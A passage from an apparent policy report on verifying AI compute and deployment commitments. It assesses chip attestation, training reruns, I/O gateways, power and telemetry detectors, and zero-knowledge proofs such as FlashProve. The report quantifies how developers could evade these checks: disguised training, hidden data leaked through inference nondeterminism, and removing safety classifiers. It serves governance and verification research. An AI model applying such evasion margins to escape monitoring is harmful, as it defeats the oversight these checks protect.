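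The serial numbers make this negative claim possible because a missing number reveals a missing hour. A few missing hours would not invalidate the claim. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 3,200 non-reporting chips, or 1,300 at full speed. A verifier could therefore accept a few dozen broken chips without investigating each one. It would still need a register to find chips outside the scheme.

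A flexHEG could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run at a set limit. It could require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. Whoever controlled the updates would then have great power over the chips' owners, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require the approval of several states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also advises caution with any verification device that is also an enforcement tool.

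Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, although they expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari is more cautious about timing. He says on-chip counting of FLOP still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began today, the chips would therefore be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down.

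Adapting existing chips would be quicker. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, and a regulator could use those counts if the owner cooperates. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

A verifier who does not trust the owner's chips can repeat some of the work itself. In Shavit's 2023 design, the company keeps a transcript of each training run, with the code, the settings, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights. The company gives the verifier fingerprints of these records, which prevent the company from rewriting the transcript later. The verifier picks segments at random, reruns each from its opening snapshot on trusted chips, and compares the result with the company's next snapshot.

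Suppose the company saves a snapshot every hour for 90 days, dividing the run into 2,160 segments. If a tenth of them are false, rerunning 22 gives a 90% chance of catching at least one. The verifier repeats only 1% of the training, but that still takes 220,000 GPU-hours, or about three months on 100 trusted chips.

With snapshots every five minutes, the verifier could rerun 22 segments in only eight days, but the company would have to store 12 times as many snapshots as with hourly ones. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes. At that size, hourly snapshots would fill 1.7 petabytes and five-minute snapshots 21 petabytes. An exact rerun also needs other data, such as the internal state of the training algorithm.

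Rounding makes the comparison harder. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits each large sum among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences can grow until two runs of the same code on the same data end with visibly different weights.

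A verifier who demands an exact match would therefore accuse honest companies, but tolerating small differences gives a dishonest company some room to hide things. Making the chips add in a fixed order avoids this problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training by 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The slowdown could be much greater in large runs that split individual layers between chips, where existing fixed-order settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64–89%.

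A successful rerun is strong evidence that the company trained the declared model in the declared way. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, researchers still need tests for code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. A rerun also cannot reveal a run that the company never declared.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

The results of an undeclared run are of little use to a company if it can't get them out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore proposes a gateway for all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway would work as follows:

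1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either.
2. It takes fingerprints of the contents and sends only these to the verifier. The company stores the contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random. The company brings the matching data to a secure facility and shows that its declared workloads produced them.

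With 3,200 such checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of noticing if 0.1% of the records were false.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the fibre-optic cables, so the company can see that the verifier receives only fingerprints, and both can check that the gateway works properly. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side contributes one in secret. The gateway combines them after both sides have revealed theirs, so neither can control the result.

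The main remaining weakness is again inexact arithmetic. Because a rerun of a language model does not always give the same text, the verifier has to allow some variation, which could carry hidden data. The paper estimates the hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully occupied with inference and that the company controls all the output.

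*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, also from 2026, measures this leakage. All traffic passes through a "verifier interlock", which records encrypted fingerprints of it. The verifier then picks an output and checks how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. In information theory, a token that the computation gave a probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits that the computation does not explain, which is one bit if *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.014 bits if *p* is 0.99.

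On the same worst-case assumptions, a one-terabyte model could still leak in 23 days under a limit of 0.01 bits per token. To prevent this for a year, the limit would have to be about 0.0006 bits per token. This makes exact reproducibility very valuable. The gateway paper reports that inference is already exactly repeatable under fixed conditions in many systems, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that achieves this for a large model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

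The company can keep its secrets from the verifier during the recomputation. It could recompute the output inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, let the verifier recompute it inside one that the company controls, or supply a zero-knowledge proof.

Neither design has a hardware prototype. The gateway paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Its software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Similar filtering devices have reached that speed. The gateway would also need guards or cameras to ensure that the cluster had no other outside connection.

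A gateway checks what leaves the cluster but does not directly check what runs inside, so it suits some commitments better than others. During a six-month pause, a company could secretly train a model and keep the weights in the cluster until the pause ended. The verifier would need another method to detect the training.

### Telling training from inference

Inference only runs a model forwards, while each training step also runs it backwards to work out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training and inference therefore differ in power draw, memory use and temperature, which a verifier can measure without seeing the model or its data.

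In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) fitted a statistical classifier to nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected the readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 421 in which they had disguised training as something else. The classifier correctly distinguished training from other work in 98.2% of cases.

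To simulate an evader using a new kind of disguise, the researchers repeatedly fitted the classifier without one of their 20 families of disguise, then tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but it fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguises, so in the worst case the classifier missed most of the hidden training. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that were not training, which would mean roughly 300 false alarms in 10,000 permitted jobs.

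These readings are useful only if the party being monitored cannot alter them. A cloud provider is well placed to monitor a customer because the customer does not control the host machine. The provider could use the classifier to find a customer splitting a large run among several clouds. A regulator monitoring the owner of the chips would need protected hardware that does not yet exist.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power supply of an Nvidia H200 in five-second samples, 930 of ordinary workloads and 680 of disguised ones, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on model families it had not seen, according to Kimpson. Detection fell to 48–88% for one kind of disguise, but a second test for individual weight updates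 raised it to at least 98%.

In his own experiment, from November 2026, Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a model only to the permitted work, inference and idling, so the monitor needed no examples of cheating. It raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling that work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, typically after three seconds.

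The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would trigger them on many chips at once. The rate is also uncertain because less than half an hour of the test was inference, and seeing no false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a rate as high as six an hour.

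The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake immediately. But if some training took place during the recording, the monitor could learn to accept training and raise no alarm. A verifier would have to supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still worked. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent software change. Kimpson tested only a small model, with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor.

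### Reading the power meter

One meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is pessimistic about this approach, because the size of the load does not identify AI work and the distinctive traffic between the chips never leaves the building.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try to detect training from the rhythm of a datacentre's power use instead of its size. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same pace. The pace drifts, and they follow it with a tracking method from sonar. In simulations with power measured at least twice a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

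Only one of the eight disguises tested worked against the tracker. At its most extreme, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed for an equally good model by 93–267%. This is encouraging, because a cheater who needs more compute also needs more chips, which are easier to find. But all the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a regular cycle can set off the detector.

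A meter is less useful for measuring how much computation took place, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden work a given amount of energy could conceal. Leaving aside the chip's spare capacity, which sets a separate limit, the most that could be hidden is:

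hidden work = [(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared work + *E*] ÷ *r*_hidden

Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, *r*_hidden is the least a hidden operation could plausibly use, and *E* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads.

Suppose a company declares 100 units of work, which might plausibly cost between 0.8 and 1.2 joules each, and hidden work costs at least 0.5 joules a unit. The verifier has to accept a total of 120 joules as honest. If the declared work really took only 80, the other 40 could have paid for 80 units of hidden work. If the verifier reruns the declared work and finds that it costs between 0.98 and 1.02 joules, at most 8 units could be hidden. (Both results ignore overheads.)

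Calculations based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips show that a power reading alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. The 116% figure is a cautious upper limit, but one way of scheduling the work would conceal at least 41%. If the verifier can rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the limit falls to 5.9% in the best case.

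The example cluster could perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at full speed. Hiding 41% of that would allow a secret run of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold, while hiding 5.9% would allow 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Power meters and reruns are therefore much more effective together than either is alone.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a company could prove that it has weights with fingerprint C and data with fingerprint B, and that one step of the declared training program turns them into weights with fingerprint D. The verifier would check a short file and never see the weights or the data. The verifier would not have to trust the chips that performed the training, because a false statement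 would almost certainly fail the check.

However, producing a proof usually takes far more computation than the work it describes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives an estimate of about 500,000 times as much for training. At that rate, the example cluster would need more than 120,000 years to prove its 90-day run. Existing systems also handle only small tasks. One takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of inference by a 13-billion-parameter model, and another takes about 250 seconds for one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning. Both replace the chip's rounded arithmetic with an exact substitute, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

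Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proving only random samples would avoid most of the computation needed to prove a whole training run. The company would train normally while its chips fingerprinted intermediate results, and an auditor's devices would fingerprint the traffic between servers. The auditor would then choose a training step and some of the numbers in it. The company would rerun that step and prove that those numbers followed from the declared program. Each proof would also include a running total of FLOP, so the company could no longer produce a valid proof once the run exceeded its declared limit.

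In this design, checking 4,605 sampled numbers would almost certainly expose a calculation in which at least 1% of the numbers were wrong. If only 0.01% were wrong, the chance of detection would be about 37%. The method therefore works best for detecting large departures from the declared program, such as using a bigger model.

The preprint estimates that the system, which nobody has built, would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or mid-2029. Most of the added cost comes from fixed-order arithmetic, and the estimate for that part comes from the eight-chip test on a much smaller model. The cost estimate also assumes a way of dividing the model among chips that avoids the heavy loss of bandwidth.

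The preprint lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass of training, for a model with even a million parameters. This presumably means full training in the chip's own arithmetic, since the preprint also describes the fine-tuning system. If such a proof is impossible, the whole protocol would need a new design. The current version also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading developers use at least one of these. The preprint is a detailed research plan, but the evidence does not fully support its title.

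### How the methods compare

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Readiness | Cost | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | The maker and its signing keys; the chip's resistance to tampering | In commercial use | Low on chips that support it | What the software was for; what other chips did |
| Workload certificates and flexHEGs | The design, the factory and the enclosure | Needs research; perhaps 2032–34 for wide use | New hardware; unknown loss of speed | Anything on chips outside the scheme |
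| Rerunning training | Its own cluster | Exact repetition shown on eight chips | Storage, trusted chips and some loss of speed | Runs that the company did not declare |
| Traffic recording | Its own processors, inspectable optical parts and guards on the building | Designs and a software simulation | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration | Work whose results have not left the cluster |
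| Built-in readings | That the owner has not altered them | Tested on up to eight chips at once | Almost nothing | The purpose of the training; the best-disguised runs |
| Current sensor on each chip | The sensor and the reference recording | Tested on single chips | A sensor for every chip | What the undeclared work was |
| Power meter for a building | The meter | Detection tested only in simulation | One meter per site | How much computation took place; the purpose of any training |
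| Zero-knowledge proofs | The published proof software and the auditor's network devices | Unbuilt; claimed for about mid-2029 | Claimed 2–10% of training cost | Runs that the company did not declare |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that owners could probably circumvent all the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. It recommends combining these methods with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which need little new technology.

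A cooperative company could help with the testing now. The detection prototypes used only Nvidia GPUs, at most eight at a time. Anthropic also uses other makers' chips, so a verifier would first need labelled recordings of ordinary work on each type of chip, made on clusters of realistic size.

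## Proving which model is deployed

Sensors and chip logs can help show whether a chip is training a model or running one. Deployment commitments usually depend on which model is running, and with what protections. Companies make four claims of this kind:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model served is the one outsiders evaluated | A link between customers' replies and the evaluated weights | Replies that nobody checked; different hidden instructions |
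| A stated safeguard is running | Attestation of the server's software, and test prompts | Some customers may bypass it; it may work badly |
| A new model is not yet in use inside the company | The date training ended, and a log of every job that loaded the weights | An unlogged copy |
| A withdrawn model is no longer served | An account of every copy and who can use it | An unlogged copy; private customers |

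Customers can examine a reply for signs of which model produced it or whether a filter was on. When a company uses a new model internally, outsiders have no output to examine. Customers who can still get a withdrawn model may be glad to have it and not report it. Claims that a model isn't being used internally or is no longer available can also be made false by a single copy of the weights on an unlisted server.

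### How FlashProve works

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model a reply matches. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security. It works in three steps:

1. The provider computes a fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it as a 6.5 MB file. This takes about 39 minutes and does not reveal the weights.
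2. After answering a request, the provider runs the text through an exact version of the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the model with this fingerprint would have chosen the token being checked.
3. The customer runs a checking program on the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof. This needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

Anthropic tested its proof system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Each proof covered up to 1,024 tokens, was about 19 MB, and took about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens per second in total while working on 24 requests at once, so a full batch would take nearly four minutes. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que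 permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Proving still took roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, widely used software for running models, needed for the same text. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with processing a prompt. Writing a reply one token at a time uses more GPU time per token, so the multiple for a whole request is probably lower. A provider could also prove a random 1% of its replies, which would reduce the extra GPU time to between 0.7 and 0.95 times that of prompt processing. It would have to fingerprint all its replies before anyone chose which ones to prove, because otherwise it could replace the incriminating ones.

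Each fingerprint covers about 16 million requests, so a service that proved 10 million replies a day would need a new one every day and a half. Its customers would need to know each time that the model was still the same.

If customers get the fingerprint from the provider, the proof shows only that the reply matches some model the provider chose. Ticong says the fingerprint has to come from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. An outside evaluator could vouch for the model without seeing the weights, by requiring a proof with each reply during its tests and then publishing the fingerprint those proofs matched. Customers could check their own proofs against it. Any later fine-tuning, even slight, would change the fingerprint, and the evaluator would have to decide whether its results still applied.

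*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as both technically tractable and commercially useful. FlashProve is not ready for this use because it works only on mixture-of-experts models, and 1,024 tokens is much shorter than many real conversations. The checker also needs the full prompt, but commercial chatbots often add hidden instructions. Anthropic has mathematical proofs that the protocol is secure, but they do not cover the fast checking program. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

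### Why none of 192 ordinary replies matched

A proof needs one exact answer, but AI chips use rounded floating-point arithmetic, which does not reliably give one. FlashProve therefore uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers compared this integer version with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software. None of the replies matched the integer model's top choice at every token. The researchers scored the replies but did not produce full proofs for them.

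This is not evidence that anyone substituted a model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival proof system, cites figures from Anthropic showing that the integer version's top choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token in a 100-token reply has an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the chance that all of them match is 0.932^100, or about 0.09%. An honest provider would therefore expect no complete matches among 192 such replies. Chatbots also commonly pick tokens with some randomness, which would cause further mismatches.

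A reply that passes the strict check is good evidence that the provider ran the promised model, but a failure is hardly evidence of anything, because a provider running exactly that model in the normal way would fail almost every time if the check covered the whole reply. Anthropic's main benchmark avoided most of this problem by checking one token per request, but that leaves the rest of the reply unproved. If a cheaper model picked the same token 70% of the time, 70% of its replies could pass, and the customer would need proofs for several replies to notice the substitution.

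FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token and tolerates some departures from the top choice, but the right tolerance is hard to set. In Solberg's tests on another model, Qwen2.5-32B, two standard 8-bit versions, which use less memory than the 16-bit original, chose a different top token at 4.5% and 6.1% of positions. Those rates are lower than the 6.8–9.4% for FlashProve's integer version. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a tolerance wide enough to accept honest floating-point replies might also accept replies from a provider that had quietly switched to a compressed model.

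Another solution is to give customers the integer version itself, as Solberg proposes. The proof can then cover the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops, whereas FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short. Customers would get a slightly worse model. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so the current system is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

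*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary floating-point software and checks random parts of its calculation, allowing for rounding. This would remove the mismatch, but at the default settings a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Reducing that to 10% would require 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce a proof. The preprint is by one independent researcher. In its main test, proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 570 seconds, about 100 times as long as generating it.

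### Cheaper ways to identify a model

Statistical tests need no help from the provider. The tester repeatedly sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source.

These tests work well when the provider has replaced the model completely, but poorly when it substitutes another model only occasionally. Suppose the promised model begins its answer to a prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. If the provider has switched entirely, about 65 replies are enough to tell, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If it sends only a fifth of requests to the cheaper model, "Yes" appears 56% of the time and the tester needs about 1,650 replies. A real test would compare much more than one word, but occasional substitution would still be harder to detect. Song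 cites earlier research in which tests of this kind failed when the provider substituted 20% of replies or fewer.

A positive result also doesn't reveal the cause. New hidden instructions could change the replies as much as a new model would.

**Recomputing replies** is more precise, but the checker needs the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider saves a short code derived from the model's internal values as the model writes a reply. The checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for rounding. Processing a finished reply this way is much faster than writing one. The code takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 1,024-token reply needs about 8 kilobytes, less than 1/2,000 the size of a FlashProve proof.

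In their own tests, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. MATS, a research training programme, reports that a related method, Activation-DiFR, can detect a model compressed to 4 bits from two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. This means the method would rate a random compressed sample as more suspicious than a random genuine one over 99.9% of the time. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the checker sets the threshold. Song reports that SVIP, a method from 2024, missed fewer than 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of genuine replies.

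Customers of a closed model can't do any of this, because they don't have the weights. An auditor could instead recompute a random sample of replies on a trusted machine inside the company. The sample shouldn't come only from the company's log, because a company that served the wrong model could leave that model's replies out. Customers could also submit replies they had received, or the auditor could send requests from ordinary accounts.

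With **attested servers**, the customer checks the server's signed start-up report instead of repeating the calculation. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which protected mode reduced throughput by only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15.4% with one.

Attestation has no error rate comparable to those of the other methods. It fails when someone steals a key or breaks the protection, and tests on honest machines can't measure how often that happens. It also requires trust in the chip maker. Song objects that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which matter to Anthropic. However, *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, describes a Google design from November 2025 that gives a TPU server its credentials only after checking its attestation. Google makes both the chips and the model here, so an outsider would have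 to trust a single company.

Recomputing a random sample is probably the best option currently for an evaluator that wants to know whether its results apply to the public model. It works with ordinary floating-point software, takes little compute, and embedded evaluators can already ask for it. Customers who trust the chip maker more than they trust an auditor would do better with attestation.

### Checking that a safeguard is running

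Some safeguards are part of the weights, such as training a model to refuse questions about weapons. Any method that identifies the weights also confirms that this training is present. Other safeguards are separate programs, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous prompts. A company could remove such a classifier without changing the model's fingerprint.

The classifier is usually a model too, so in principle the provider could fingerprint it and prove that the classifier had rated a given prompt as safe. Song excludes external classifiers from the first version of FlashProve-Next but suggests fingerprinting them separately. Attestation is more practical. A server could report the fingerprints of the model, the classifier and the settings, including the score at which the classifier blocks a prompt. The settings matter because a classifier with a threshold of 100% would run on every request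 without blocking any.

In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched a system that could make this harder to evade, according to noze. Its key server releases keys only to machines whose start-up record matches an approved one. If the weights are encrypted and the approved software includes the classifier, a server without the classifier could not decrypt the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technology as a way to protect weights and users' data, but the same check could enforce a safeguard. An outsider would have to approve the list of permitted software, because otherwise the company could add a version with no classifier.

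An auditor would also need to test the safeguard with real prompts, since attestation cannot show that a classifier recognises dangerous questions. A few hundred test prompts would probably reveal a classifier that was off for a random 1% of traffic. But if it was off only for one large customer, test prompts from other accounts wouldn't reveal it. Companies make legitimate exceptions, such as giving vetted security researchers a less restricted model, so a commitment that a safeguard is "always on" should come with a list of the exempt accounts.

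Compute accounts can provide a rough second check. If OpenAI's logs showed that monitoring used 5% as much compute as the inference it covers, instead of the roughly 20% the company estimates, an auditor would have good reason to ask which traffic was unmonitored.

### Checking that a model is gone

When the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, anyone could see that the public service had closed, but they could not tell from that whether selected customers or Anthropic's own staff still had the model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic breached the order, but a company trying to evade such an order could serve the old model to a few private customers or rename it.

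Outsiders have some chance of detecting a renamed model. They could save a few thousand replies from the old model before its withdrawal and use a statistical test to compare them with replies from the supposedly new model.

A regulator could go further by listing the approved models and requiring a proof with every reply. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is supporting regulators who allow only approved models. Under this rule, a withdrawn model couldn't produce a valid proof. The list has to name approved models rather than banned ones, because one more step of fine-tuning would give a banned model a new fingerprint that wasn't on the list. The rule would also depend on customers rejecting replies without a proof, and a private customer who wanted the withdrawn model would have no reason to reject them.

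Proving that the weights no longer exist is harder still. If every copy is encrypted, an inspector can watch the company destroy the key, but can't see a copy that somebody decrypted and saved elsewhere earlier. For a model whose weights are already public, withdrawal means only that the original developer has stopped serving it.

### A 60-day delay before internal use

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and promises not to use it internally until 30 April. In the meantime, it serves an older model to customers and attaches a valid proof to every reply.

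On 10 March the company breaks its promise and lets 500 engineers write code with the new model, running on 200 chips. Customers still get replies from the older model, with valid proofs. They would have received the same replies and proofs if the company had kept its promise, so examining them can't reveal the breach. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) suggests that FlashProve could help auditors check commitments about how companies use their computing capacity. FlashProve could confirm which model did a job that the company declared, but the company didn't declare the engineers' work.

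Compute accounts would probably miss it too. In 50 days, 200 chips supply 240,000 GPU-hours. That is 0.04% of what a fleet of 500,000 chips supplies in the same period, far below the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect. A power meter would be no better, because the engineers' requests look like any other inference.

An auditor would need records about the new model itself:

- **The end of training.** The company files a fingerprint of the finished weights with an outside register on 1 March. Otherwise it could claim in April that training had really ended in January and the 60 days were over.
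- **Access to the weights.** A key server, which the research staff do not control, logs every machine that decrypts the model, with the time and the person responsible.
- **Inference jobs.** Every cluster logs which model each job used and which account started it. This would show whether a machine that loaded the weights for an approved test later did other work.
- **Permitted tests.** The company lists the safety tests it plans to run, keeps the transcripts, and records where the output went.

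Suppose the key server recorded 41 releases of the key during the 60 days, and the company can match 40 of them to approved tests. The auditor then only has to investigate one release, which is much easier than searching 600 million GPU-hours for 240,000 suspicious ones.

These records depend on the key server tracking every copy. During training, the weights are in the memory of thousands of chips, and the company regularly saves them in case of a failure. A copy saved on 27 February would be almost identical to the finished model but have a different fingerprint. The promise therefore has to cover every copy saved during the training run and any model the company later trains from one. The company would also have to encrypt the copies from the start of training, because a log that begins on 1 March would not include a copy made in February.

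A ban on all internal use would be the easiest to check, but it would also prevent the safety tests that are a main reason for the delay. If the company allows tests, somebody has to decide whether a given job was a test. An engineer could ask the model to speed up the company's training code, record this as a test of the model's programming ability, and then use the answer. The logs would show an approved job on an approved machine. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the test transcripts with the code that engineers added to the company's systems in the same weeks, or hear about it from the staff.

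## The case for mandatory registration, and the objections

Nearly all the evidence for checking a 60-day delay would be in the company's own systems, and no law yet obliges a company to keep it or hand it over. The argument for such a law has five premises:

1. How much compute a developer uses, and for what, is a good guide to the conduct that worries people.
2. A record of that compute can be complete enough to rely on.
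3. Outsiders can check the record without learning secrets that a company or country needs to keep.
4. Someone will discover false entries in time and punish them.
5. Companies will not provide an adequate record voluntarily.

If all five claims are true, governments should require developers, cloud providers and chip owners to register large clusters and training runs, and to accept outside checks on what they file. The argument is easier to defend for a national law than for an agreement between rival states, because a court can order a company to produce its logs, but nobody can order the Chinese or American government to do so.

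### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP this year might need a tenth of that later, and a law with a fixed threshold would no longer cover it.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. Their direct estimates of the annual reduction in compute range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median of about 10, and they consider these figures quite unreliable. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, MIRI, a research institute that supports an international halt to frontier AI, tracks the model that needed the least compute to reach each level of ability. On that measure,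 the compute needed halves every two months.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of three to four a year. Estimates differ partly because the least compute needed to reach a given capability can fall faster than the industry average. Epoch AI also warns, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that all such estimates depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions.

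The difference matters a great deal for a register. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability now takes 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long it would be before someone could train such a model in 90 days, at 40% utilisation, on 1,000 H100s or on a single H100. A site below a 1 MW registration threshold could hold about 1,000 H100s at most. The single-H100 figures ignore the chip's memory limits.

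| Annual saving in compute | 1,000 chips | One chip |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3.2 years | 9.4 years |
| Factor of 10 | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Factor of 60 | 10 months | 2.5 years |

Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters. He thinks compute-based regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. Companies can also make a finished model more capable by running it longer on each problem, which doesn't add to its training compute.

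However, compute is still a good guide to which developers are in the lead. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to their training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in the period. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to score a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when the researchers included small ones. A register of large runs would therefore be more useful for monitoring a promise to slow frontier development than for preventing others from gaining a capability that already exists.

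Even at the frontier, a FLOP count is only a rough measure of capability. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Their data end in March 2025, and the kind of test they used may not reflect dangerous abilities such as hacking.

Another reply is that better algorithms depend on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by researchers at the University of Chicago, reports that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer. At very small scale, all the innovations tested together reduced the compute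 needed by a factor of only about eight, compared with an estimated total of about 3,360 at much larger scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms.

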